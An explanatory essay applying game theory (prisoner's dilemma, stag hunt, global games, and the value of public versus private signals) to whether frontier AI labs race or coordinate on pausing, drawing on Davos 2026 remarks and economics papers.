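# How Public Signals and Discussion Shift AI Developers' Beliefs About Racing and Coordination

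## What developers need to know about their rivals, and how they find out

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability. Each decides how fast to build partly by guessing how fast the others are moving and whether they would slow down if it did. Developers base these guesses on product launches, benchmark scores, leaks, essays, open letters and a great deal of commentary. A lab that expects to fall behind has a reason to race, which means developing as fast as possible even if that makes development less safe, but it may have a reason to pause, which means stopping or postponing a training run or release for a time, if it expects its rivals to hold back.

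At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also wanted a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins with this exchange and, as most people would, takes it to mean that both companies want a slower pace on condition that their competitors slow down too.

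Accounts of these remarks differ. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, a newsletter piece from the same week, places Hassabis's answer in a different panel from Amodei's remarks. A machine-made transcript from the World Economic Forum attributes the statement that a slower pace "would be better for the world" to Hassabis, while the summary in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attributes it to Amodei. This matters little, because Amodei also said in that session that he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline and wished the world had five to ten years.

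More importantly, Amodei was pessimistic about states but optimistic about the other lab on the stage (OpenAI was not there). The agreement he thought would be so hard to enforce was one with "geopolitical adversaries", and it came up in a discussion of chip sales to China. Without those sales, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

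A lab doesn't need to know about its rivals if it would make the same choice, to pause or to race, whatever they did. The "if" in Hassabis's answer means that his lab's conduct depends on what it believes about others. Whether labs really are in that position depends on what they stand to gain and lose, as two small games show.

### Two games

The usual picture of an AI race is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a version with these payoffs, the lab's own first and its rival's second. (Their players are mainly nations, and they set the game out as a view they mean to reject. Only the order of the numbers matters.)

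| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival pauses, a lab earns 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the lab earns 2 by racing and nothing by pausing. Let $p$ be the lab's estimate of the probability that its rival pauses. The expected payoff is $4p + 2(1-p)$ for racing and $3p$ for pausing, so racing is better by $2 - p$, which is positive for every possible $p$. Even if the rival publishes a sincere essay about restraint and the lab fully believes it, the lab still does better by racing. If both labs reason this way, each earns 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had paused.

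Now add a disaster. Suppose that once anyone races, both labs bear an expected loss of 2, and that the loss is the same whether one lab races or both do. (Fudenberg and Koh assume something similar: in their model only the leader's technology sets the risk.) Taking 2 away from everybody in every cell where somebody races gives a different game:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
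| **Lab races** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The lab now does better to pause if its rival pauses. If the rival races, the lab still does better to race, since the danger exists either way and the lab would rather have the lead. Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes. The lab's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do, and pausing is the better bet once $p$ exceeds 2/3.

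For an expected loss of size $d$, the same calculation gives a threshold of $p > 2/(1+d)$. When $d$ is below 1, no belief about the rival is enough to justify a pause, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At $d = 3$, the threshold is one half. News that raises developers' estimates of $d$ can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and further increases reduce how much they must trust their rivals to pause.

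Hassabis's answer at Davos doesn't show whether the labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In Transformer's account, he was asked about a pause that every company and country joined, and a yes to that fits either game. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a deal that bound everyone, because 3 beats 2, but it would not keep pausing if its rivals were going to pause regardless. Transformer called the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

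### Which game the labs are in

Researchers disagree about this too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study of two countries, finds that both are likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. Otherwise they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and add that one side's conduct can influence the other's. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the same two firms can be in both situations at different times, because a firm races whatever its rival does when risk is low, but at high risk it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops.

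The most detailed map comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that argues for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. Two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. Its players are again states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. Four combinations of stable outcomes can follow, and the authors call them "strategic worlds":

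- In **Safe Harmony** catastrophe looks so costly that both sides pause, and neither needs persuading.
- In **Preemption** both race, because each fears the other's lead more than it fears the catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In **Trust** both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each worries about pausing alone. This is the stag hunt.
- In **Subversion** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard, who sees a chance to overtake, races.

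Which world the players are in depends on the cost of losing control, $C$, measured against a safe win worth 1. A player pauses alongside a pausing rival when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)(1-P) - 1,$$

and pauses even against a racing rival when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)(1-P) - 1.$$

Here $P$ is the player's chance of winning when both sides act alike, and $W$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 (winner takes all). The safety level when racing, $s$, is 0.85. $B$ is the boost in speed from racing, equal to $(1-s)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about whether the technology is feasible. The term $(1-P)$ has a large effect, because the more likely a player is to lose, the more it must fear the catastrophe before it will hold back.

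The table below shows what the formulas give for winner-takes-all stakes and $\sigma = 0.1$, one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot. In the last column, the frontrunner leads by 0.2, which is enough to win 88% of the time if both developers behave alike.

| Cost of lost control (safe win = 1) | Rivals level | One rival clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
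| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In the second row, where the cost is 3, two equal rivals could talk each other into a pause. If one has a clear lead, talk is useless because the laggard races whatever it believes about the leader. At a cost of 5, the same lead helps, because the leader stops regardless of what the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to stop too.

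Applying this model to companies takes some care. It assumes that the game happens once and that both sides know the same $C$, but labs disagree about $C$. Losing to another company is also presumably less dire than losing to a rival superpower, which would make $W$ smaller and lower all the thresholds. Still, the model shows why a lab has to know how far apart it and its rival are, and how dangerous the technology is, before it can tell whether the rival's promises matter.

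### Speed, danger and intentions

Signals about rivals fall into the same categories. Some are about a rival's speed, such as model releases, benchmark results, purchases of computing power, and leaks about training runs. Others are about the danger, such as accidents with deployed systems or evaluations that find a model can do something harmful. A third group is about intentions, which labs show in essays, pledges, and actual pauses. The largest burst of signals about intentions came in September 2026, when the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

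Real events rarely fit one category. If a lab halts a training run after an accident, its rivals learn about the danger and about the lab's willingness to stop, but they may also conclude that it has lost a month. The Davos session was similarly mixed. Amodei and Hassabis both wished for more time, but in the same half hour Amodei said that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, and that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in each of three years. Hassabis said that Google DeepMind was shipping its models into products more and more quickly. A rival in the audience could reasonably have become more hopeful about coordination or more worried about falling behind.

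### Who else heard it

What a signal does to a lab depends on its content, on its reliability, and on who else received it.

No signal is perfectly reliable. Each contains some random error, or noise, like a bathroom scale that reads slightly high on some mornings and slightly low on others. Statisticians measure reliability as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, so a scale whose typical error is half as large has four times the precision. A benchmark score is a noisy measure of a rival's ability, and a rumour about its next model is usually noisier.

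A private signal reaches only one party, as when a friend who works for the railway texts a passenger that the 8:15 will not run. A public signal reaches everyone, and everyone knows that it has, as when the platform loudspeaker announces the same news. After the announcement, each passenger can also predict that the others will head for the bus. Among AI labs, a published leaderboard is a public signal. A lab's own unpublished test results, or what a new recruit lets slip about a former employer, are closer to private signals.

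Predictions of that sort rest on higher-order beliefs, or beliefs about what other people believe. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than at their favourite. Each friend's choice depends on where they expect the other to go, so each must also predict what the other expects. The stag hunt above has the same structure. The lab will pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will pause, and the rival, which has the same payoffs, needs to be equally sure of the lab. A lab that completely trusts its rival's good intentions may therefore still race if it suspects that the rival doesn't trust the lab.

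The regress stops only with common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the organiser of a dinner blind-copies ten guests on an email about a change of restaurant, each guest knows the new address but can't be sure that the others do. They could be almost sure if she made all ten names visible. Abraham and colleagues judge that countries will still have reason to accelerate until coordination rests on common knowledge of the risks, which requires much more than each government being privately worried. In models called global games, common knowledge is slightly imperfect, and even small imperfections matter.

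### What outsiders cannot see

Most signals about speed concern models that a company has released, but the models that matter most to a race may be unreleased. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. According to the updated text of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI staff seem to have worked with GPT-5.5 before its public release, as Anthropic staff did with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

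The gap may widen. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees said that internal use could speed up the developer's own research, and that competitors could distill a released model by training a cheaper one on its outputs. They also named factors that work against secrecy, including commercial pressure, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting. The sample is small, and the answers are only expectations.

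*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes two things that stay hidden from rivals. One is the ability of unreleased models, which outsiders can hardly assess. The other is how a lab uses its models for privileged work such as AI research, which can stay secret even when the model itself is on public sale. A rival that buys access to the model can measure how well it writes code, but not how much that code contributes to the lab's next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that such internal choices shape what the company will release later and when. Published research used to reveal some of this, but Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* notes a pullback in open research.

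The delay before release skews comparisons between labs. If two equally advanced labs each hold their models for six months before release, each sees only its rival's released model and appears to itself to be six months ahead. A sensible lab corrects for the delay, but it has to guess how large the correction should be, and a nervous lab can overcorrect and wrongly conclude that its rival is secretly ahead. The delay also makes intentions harder to judge. A lab that has stopped training but is still launching finished models looks from outside as if it is racing, while one that postpones a launch but trains at full speed looks cautious.

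To change a lab's conduct, a signal first has to change what the lab believes about its rival. Where the game is a stag hunt, the signal also has to change what the lab thinks its rival believes, or the lab will expect to be pausing alone. These changes in belief give the lab a reason to act differently, but executives who are sincerely alarmed can still train the next model on schedule. Even a lab that slows down after a rival's appeal may have been about to do so anyway, because it was short of chips or a training run had failed.

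## How small doubts about rivals can tip labs into racing

A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one two labs will reach. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced global games, a method for working out which outcome two careful reasoners would reach. Instead of knowing the payoffs exactly, each player sees them with a little private noise. Even a tiny amount can eliminate one of the two outcomes. Economists have since applied the method to bank runs, currency crises and other cases in which people do something harmful mainly because they expect others to do it. The derivation below follows the survey *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000).

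### Two labs that know the danger

Suppose two labs each choose to pause or race, and let θ be each lab's expected loss if one lab races. The table shows one lab's payoffs, and the rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 0 | −3 − θ |
| **Lab races** | 1 − θ | 1 − 1.25θ |

The 1 is what a lab gains by racing and the 3 is what it loses by falling behind. The 1.25 reflects the extra danger when two labs race instead of one. All three numbers are made up.

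The analysis is simple if both labs know θ. Against a rival that pauses, racing earns 1 − θ and pausing earns nothing, so a lab prefers to pause once θ is above 1. Against a rival that races, racing is better by 4 − θ/4, so a lab prefers to race until θ reaches 16. Whatever its rival does, a lab therefore races when θ is below 1 and pauses when θ is above 16. Between those values, both labs pausing and both labs racing are equilibria.

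What decides the matter in that range is how confident the lab is that its rival will pause. Pausing is the better bet when the probability $p$ of a pause by the rival satisfies

$$p > \frac{16-\theta}{12+3\theta}.$$

The lab needs to be 78% sure at a danger of 2, 50% at 4, and 22% at 8. The model does not yet determine how sure the lab should be.

### What a little noise does

Now give each lab its own estimate of θ, perhaps from unpublished safety tests. Each estimate equals the true θ plus a random error, the two errors are independent, and the labs have no other information about θ. To keep the algebra exact, let each lab treat its own estimate as its loss. (If the loss depends on the true θ instead, Morris and Shin show that the answer is the same in the limit as the noise vanishes.)

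A lab whose estimate is below 1 races. A lab with an estimate of 1.2 would like a joint pause, but only if it is 95% sure that its rival will pause too. There is a fair chance that the rival's estimate is below 1, in which case the rival will certainly race, so this lab races as well. Its rival can work that out, so even a lab with an estimate of 1.4 has reason to worry, and the same doubt spreads to labs with higher estimates. Similar reasoning starts from the highest estimates and works down. A lab with an estimate just under 16 needs hardly any confidence that its rival will pause, and there is a good chance that the rival's estimate is above 16, so it pauses.

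With normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1, the first few rounds of this reasoning give:

| Round of reasoning | Labs certainly race below | Labs certainly pause above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| In the limit | 4 | 4 |

Game theorists call this procedure iterated deletion of dominated strategies. It leaves one threshold strategy, a rule of the form "pause if my estimate is above $k$, otherwise race".

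To find $k$ directly, take a lab whose estimate is exactly $k$ and whose rival follows the rule. The rival will pause if its own estimate is above $k$. The lab has no reason to think that it has read the danger higher or lower than its rival did, so it gives even odds to the rival's estimate being above its own. Since its own estimate is $k$, it also gives even odds to the rival pausing. At the threshold it must be indifferent between its two options:

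$$\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(-3-k) = \tfrac12(1-k) + \tfrac12(1-1.25k).$$

This gives $1.25k = 5$, so $k = 4$.

The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the noise. If both labs' tests became ten times as accurate, the reasoning would take more rounds but the threshold would still be 4. Morris and Shin remark that "a 'grain of doubt'" about the opponent has large consequences. A lab that estimates the danger at 6, with a typical error of 0.1, is still practically certain that its rival will pause. Only a lab whose estimate is right at the threshold is in real doubt, but that doubt determines where the threshold lies, and every other lab's confidence depends on where it lies.

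Executives don't have to reason through endless rounds of this. Morris and Shin point out that an executive can reach the same decision by estimating θ, assuming that the rival is equally likely to pause or race, and choosing whatever is best on that assumption. With many rivals, the equivalent is to treat every possible share of them pausing as equally likely. The assumed odds are usually wrong, but the resulting action is the equilibrium one. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, a later theoretical paper, describes the support for the method from laboratory experiments as strong.

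In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant outcome is the one in which each player takes the action that is best if the other is equally likely to choose either action. Carlsson and van Damme proved that, in games with two players and two actions each, players always end up at the risk-dominant outcome as the noise in their information about payoffs shrinks toward zero. In the previous section's stag hunt, racing was risk-dominant because a lab had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself.

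When the noise is not tiny, the labs can also make different choices. If the true danger is 5 and the typical error is 1, each lab has an 84% chance of pausing. Both pause 71% of the time, but 27% of the time one pauses while the other races.

### Racing that neither lab wants

When the danger is between 1 and 4, both labs race although both would prefer a joint pause. At a danger of 3, each gets a payoff of −2.75, when a joint pause would have given it 0. Neither lab is reckless or has misjudged the danger, and each would pause if it were 62% sure that the other would too. A 50% chance isn't enough because the loss from pausing alone is so large.

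The loss from falling behind can change while the danger stays the same. Suppose a convincing forecast persuades both labs that whoever automates AI research first will stay ahead for years, and this loss rises from 3 to 6. The indifference condition becomes $1.25k = 8$, and the threshold rises to 6.4. At a danger of 5, the labs used to pause, but now they race and each loses 5.25. They have learned nothing new about the danger, and a joint pause is worth the same as before. The loss of 6 applies only when a lab pauses alone, which almost never happens when the noise is small.

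Only one lab needs to believe the forecast, provided that the other knows it does. When the labs differ, risk dominance compares products. Pausing wins if the product of what the two labs would lose by racing against a pausing rival is larger than the product of what they would lose by pausing against a racing one. With losses from falling behind of 3 and 6, the condition is

$$(\theta-1)^2 > \left(4-\tfrac{\theta}{4}\right)\left(7-\tfrac{\theta}{4}\right),$$

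which holds above roughly 5. At a danger of 4.5, the lab whose own fears never changed will now race as well, because it expects its frightened rival to.

*Global Games*, Yildiz's lecture notes for MIT, describes a similar model, Morris and Shin's 1998 model of currency attacks. Speculators decide whether to bet against a fixed exchange rate, and the government stops defending the rate if enough of them do. Let $a$ be the share of speculators who must attack to make the government give up, $g$ the gain from a successful attack, and $t$ the cost of attacking. If every level of participation is equally likely, an attack succeeds with probability $1-a$, so speculators attack when $(1-a)g > t$. A bigger gain therefore makes an attack more likely even if the country's economy is no weaker.

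### Fear and temptation in armed conflict

The closest precedent for using this method on a dangerous rivalry is *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010), which studies two armed groups that choose each period between keeping the peace and launching a surprise attack. If both keep the peace, each gets π and the game continues. Once either attacks, a group gets $F$ if it struck first, $W$ if both struck at once and $S$ if it was the victim, where $F > W > S$. Each group discounts future payoffs by a factor δ per period, so lasting peace is worth π/(1 − δ).

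If both groups know π, peace can last as long as $F$ is no greater than π/(1 − δ). Only the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour matters, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects to be attacked. With slightly noisy private estimates of π, equally armed groups can keep the peace only if

$$\left(F-\frac{\pi}{1-\delta}\right) + (W-S) < 0.$$

The second term is fear, meaning what a group gains by striking if it expects to be struck. Fear counts as much as temptation, even when the noise is vanishingly small. The same formula applies to the two labs. Their temptation is 1 − θ and their fear is 4 − θ/4, and these sum to zero at θ = 4.

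Building more weapons may not make war less likely. More weapons make war worse for an attacker, which reduces the temptation to attack, but they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack even more, which increases the fear of being attacked first. In the 2008 working paper by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, extremely destructive weapons such as nuclear bombs deter war, while intermediate ones such as semi-automatic guns may provoke it.

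Peacekeepers who arrive late are another example. They encourage attacks when payoffs are common knowledge, because they cut the attacker's punishment short. Under strategic risk, however, they can help, because they limit the victim's losses. The equivalent for AI labs would be an arrangement that reduced the loss to a lab that paused alone. Cutting that loss from 3 to 1 would lower the threshold from 4 to 2.4.

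### Waiting to see who stops

The labs in the example decide once, all at the same time, but real labs can keep training while they watch what the others do. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies players facing a joint task of uncertain difficulty that pays off only if enough of them take part. Each player can join immediately or wait to see how many have joined before deciding. Waiting reduces the payoff by a fixed proportion. For AI labs, joining corresponds to pausing, since a pause is worthwhile only if others pause too.

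The option to wait makes joining early less risky, because players who held back will follow if the task turns out to be worth doing. But it also tempts players to hold back, and the less they lose by waiting, the fewer join in the first round. Park and colleagues prove that the option makes the group better off if private estimates are precise enough or if players lose enough by waiting. Their numerical results show that otherwise it can make the group worse off than if everyone had to decide at once.

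The main results rest on two assumptions that favor waiting. The first is that there are infinitely many players, so the share who join early reveals exactly how difficult the task is. The second is that everyone who waited then picks the better outcome whenever two are possible, which removes the coordination problem from the second round. A lab watching one rival sees only a single yes-or-no decision, and it may still doubt what the rival will do next. For finite groups, Park and colleagues show only that the option to wait brings in at least as many participants as there would be without it if the penalty for waiting is large enough. A lab that keeps training while it waits for another to stop probably loses little by the delay, and its estimate of the danger is unlikely to be precise, so it may well face the conditions under which waiting does harm.

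### How well the model fits AI labs

No published model appears to apply a global game to AI labs. Searches of arXiv and the open web in October 2026 found none, though they did not cover forums or SSRN, where many economists post working papers. The nearest models leave out the private noise. Abraham and colleagues assume that all countries have the same information and perceive the risks in the same way. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, both sides know the same cost of losing control. With evenly matched rivals and the parameters used earlier, their formulas make racing dominant below a cost of about 1.6 and pausing dominant above about 8.9, and between those values the labs face a coordination game. The example has the same three ranges, with thresholds at 1 and 16, so adding private estimates of the cost would be a natural next step.

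The small number of frontier labs is not much of a problem for applying these results. Carlsson and van Damme's result is about two players, and in Morris and Shin's basic example the threshold is the same for any number of players. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that with many players and many possible actions, there is still a single outcome as the noise vanishes. But which outcome it is may depend on details of the noise that nobody knows for the labs' estimates of danger.

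Inequality between labs can make racing either more or less likely. Suppose falling behind would cost the leader 1 and the follower 5, instead of 3 each. The comparison of products then gives a threshold of 3.4, so the labs pause at a lower level of danger than equals would. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find something similar for armed groups, because a much stronger side has little to fear and a much weaker one gains little by striking first. They add that the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make an attack unattractive, and the lab calculation likewise keeps the leader's gain from racing alone at 1. If a lead makes racing alone more profitable, the threshold rises again. If the gap is large enough, the game may no longer be a coordination game, as when the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' work races whatever it believes about the leader.

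The derivation also assumes that a lab finds pausing more attractive when a rival pauses. This always holds in the example, but a lab might instead see a rival's pause as its best chance to win. Morris and Shin show that if this happens near the threshold, the threshold rule isn't an equilibrium for some forms of noise.

Labs also choose again every few months and watch one another in between, which is harder to account for. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms making repeated choices without private noise. In one equilibrium, the firm behind always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Perpetual racing can also be an equilibrium, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Under a further condition on how heavily firms discount the future, racing is the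 only outcome when capability starts level with safety. Adding noise to a repeated game may still leave more than one possible outcome. Yildiz describes a 2019 model he developed with Morris in which players have only one reasonable action after a large shock, but may continue what they were doing in quieter periods.

The most doubtful assumption is that extreme danger would make a lab pause even if its rival kept racing. In the example, this holds only because the 1.25 makes a second racing lab add to the danger. Without that added danger, a lab facing a racing rival would do better by 4 to race, however large θ was, and the reasoning from the top could not start. Labs would certainly race below a danger of 5 and might either race or pause above it. The groups in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model are in the same position, because attacking is always a best reply to an expected attack.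 The model's condition therefore shows when peace is possible but does not rule out war.

Models of AI racing differ on whether a developer would stop if its rivals carried on. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states stop unilaterally when the harm is great enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of when to deploy advanced AI, racing stays rational even under existential risk, because a small chance of controlling the technology is better than the second mover's chance of zero. Labs' public statements don't settle the question. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. This matches how a lab in the middle range would behave, but it doesn't show what the company would do if the danger became extreme and its rivals carried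 on.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the labs' private estimates must also be precise relative to the public information they share. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) acknowledge the criticism that public information can make both outcomes possible again by giving players something to coordinate on.

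## Why news that everyone hears moves behaviour more than private news

When an outside group announces an alarming safety result, each lab learns about the danger and also learns that its rival has heard the same news and is probably changing its plans. If each lab had found the result privately, it would have learned as much about the danger but much less about its rival.

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) works out how much more public news moves behaviour than private news. In its model, many people each choose a number, which they want to be close to both an unknown true value, θ, and the numbers everyone else chooses. For AI labs, the number could be how many months to test a model before releasing it. The right length depends on how dangerous the models are, but a lab that tests for much longer than its rivals loses customers, and one that tests for much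 less time looks reckless.

Each lab sees a public signal with precision α and a private signal with precision β. Let $r$, between 0 and 1, be the strength of its wish to match the others. The lab does best to choose $(1-r)$ times its own estimate of θ plus $r$ times the average choice it expects from everyone else. The model has only one equilibrium, in which every lab takes a weighted average of its two signals. The weight on the public signal is

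$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta(1-r)}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $r=0.6$, the weight on the public signal is 0.71. A lab that cared only about the facts ($r=0$) would give it a weight of 0.5, since the two signals are equally good.

Suppose a published forecast implies that four months of testing is enough, while a lab's own results imply ten. The lab's best guess is seven. It can't see the other labs' private results, but it expects them to average seven as well. Because the other labs have also read the forecast, it expects their estimates to average 5.5, halfway between four and seven. It also expects the other labs to think that everyone else's estimates average 4.75. Each further step of reasoning about what others think the others think halves the remaining distance to four. A lab that wants to match the others takes all these steps into account, so it gives the forecast extra weight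 and tests for 5.7 months instead of seven.

Nobody in this example is reasoning badly. The lab knows that the forecast is no better than its own tests, but gives the forecast more weight because its rivals will rely on it too.

### A noisy chart that everyone reads

The effect of a public signal is largest, relative to the weight its accuracy justifies, when the signal is inaccurate. The table shows how much weight a public signal receives as its typical error grows.

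| Typical error of the public signal | Facts only ($r=0$) | $r=0.6$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the private signal's | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Twice as large | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Four times as large | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

If a public benchmark chart's typical error is twice that of a lab's own measurements, the chart deserves a fifth of the weight based on accuracy alone. Labs that moderately want to match one another give it almost two fifths, and labs that want to very strongly give it more than two thirds. An executive who knows the chart is crude still has a reason to plan around it, because her rivals are doing so.

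Errors in public signals also do more damage than errors in private ones. When labs rely on their own internal tests, some may underestimate the danger while others overestimate it, so the mistakes partly cancel out across the industry. A widely read chart that understates the danger leads every lab to cut its testing at once.

All this assumes that labs want to do what their rivals do. The result reverses if they want to do the opposite, like the laggard in the first section that races because the leader has paused. When the wish to differ has a strength of 0.6, the public signal's share of the total weight drops from 0.50 to 0.38. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds the same pattern in a broader class of games. People who want to match each other respond more to public information, so their behaviour moves together, while those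 who want to differ respond more to private information, so their behaviour spreads out.

Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) applies the idea of common knowledge far beyond economics. One of his examples, which Morris and Shin summarise, is advertising. Advertisers pay more per viewer when the audience is large, and they are more likely to do so for goods with a strong social element. A messaging service, for example, is useful only if a person's friends use it too. Someone who sees it advertised during a programme that everybody watches can assume that her friends saw the advertisement as well. If the company had reached the same number of viewers through a hundred obscure programmes, each viewer would know as much about the service but couldn't assume that her friends had seen the advertisement.

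### When clear news allows two outcomes

In the example, labs could choose any number of months of testing, and small changes in belief led to small changes in behaviour. The choice between pausing and racing is closer to all-or-nothing. The main result of the previous section was that private noise leaves labs with only one possible outcome in such a choice, but a clear public signal can make more than one outcome possible again.

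*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) sets out a general form of the currency-attack model from the previous section, in which a regime collapses if enough people attack it. The regime could also be an industry's habit of racing. Suppose each of many labs decides whether to join a pause, and the pause takes hold if the share of labs that join is greater than θ, where θ represents everything that keeps the race going, such as pressure from investors. A lab that joins loses $c$ and gains 1 if the pause takes hold, while a lab that keeps racing gets nothing either way. If every lab knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, there would be two equilibria, one in which all the labs joined and one in which none did.

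Now give each lab a private signal of θ with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and give all of them a public signal with standard deviation $\sigma_z$. There is a single equilibrium, whatever the public signal turns out to be, if and only if

$$\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_z^2} \le \sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.5.$$

If the private and public deviations are both 0.5, the ratio is 2 and there is one equilibrium. If the public deviation falls to 0.4, the ratio rises to 3.1 and there can be several equilibria.

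Suppose the cost of joining is 0.5 and a public report puts θ at 0.5. If the standard deviation of the report's error is 0.5, the pause takes hold whenever the true θ is below 0.5. If it is 0.4, there are three equilibria. In one, the pause takes hold whenever θ is below 0.89. In another, it takes hold only when θ is below 0.11, and the third has a threshold between these two. An observer who had read only the report would give the pause an 83% chance in the first equilibrium and a 17% chance in the second.

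A clear public report about the danger can coordinate labs on either pausing or racing, depending on how each lab expects the others to respond. If they all expect the report to start a pause, enough of them will probably join for the pause to succeed, and if they all expect it to be ignored, hardly any will. These expectations can depend on public signals unrelated to the danger, such as the tone of that week's commentary. Economists call such signals sunspots.

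In this example, when the public signal has a deviation of 0.4, the labs have several equilibria if the report puts θ between about 0.47 and 0.53, and only one otherwise. This range widens quickly as the public signal becomes more accurate. At a deviation of 0.2, it runs from 0.18 to 0.82.

Angeletos and Werning explain the condition by how well people can predict one another. Labs with precise private information rely on it, and because it differs from lab to lab, they find one another hard to predict. Good public information makes labs easier to predict, and so easier to coordinate with. The ratio divides the private deviation by the square of the public deviation, so improving both kinds of information equally favours multiple equilibria. For instance, halving both deviations from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the ratio from 2 to 4.

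The condition treats the two kinds of information as independent, but in practice much public information comes from watching what others do. Angeletos and Werning add a financial market in which people trade on what they privately know before deciding whether to attack. When private information improves, people trade on it more aggressively, and the market price becomes a more accurate public signal. Their main version always has several equilibria when the noise is small enough, whereas there would be only one if the public signal's precision stayed fixed. They get similar results when people see a noisy measure of how many others are attacking instead of a price.

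AI labs watch one another's releases, hiring and chip purchases, so this second model may fit them better. If so, the single threshold from the previous section fits best when labs must decide without seeing much of what their rivals are doing.

### Is more public information better?

Morris and Shin also ask whether better public information leaves people better off. They measure this by how close everyone's choices are, on average, to the true value. Matching other people doesn't count, because in their model one person's gain from it is another's loss. They find that making the public signal slightly more precise does harm if

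$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} < (2r-1)(1-r).$$

This can happen only when $r$ is above one half. Everyone relies too heavily on the public signal, and the errors they take from it outweigh what they learn. Morris and Shin wrote with central banks in mind, and *The Economist* covered the result under the headline "It's not always good to talk".

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with almost the same title, argues that the result actually favours openness. The right-hand side of the condition is at most one eighth, when $r=3/4$. More public information therefore does harm only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private signal, which means its typical error is more than 2.8 times as large. Svensson thinks this is extremely unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on economic data than any private firm.

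The testing example supports him. With equal precisions of 1 and $r=0.6$, the labs' average squared error is 0.59. It would be 0.5 if they weighted the forecast only by its precision, so overreacting makes their estimates less accurate. They still do better than they would without the forecast, when the error would be 1.

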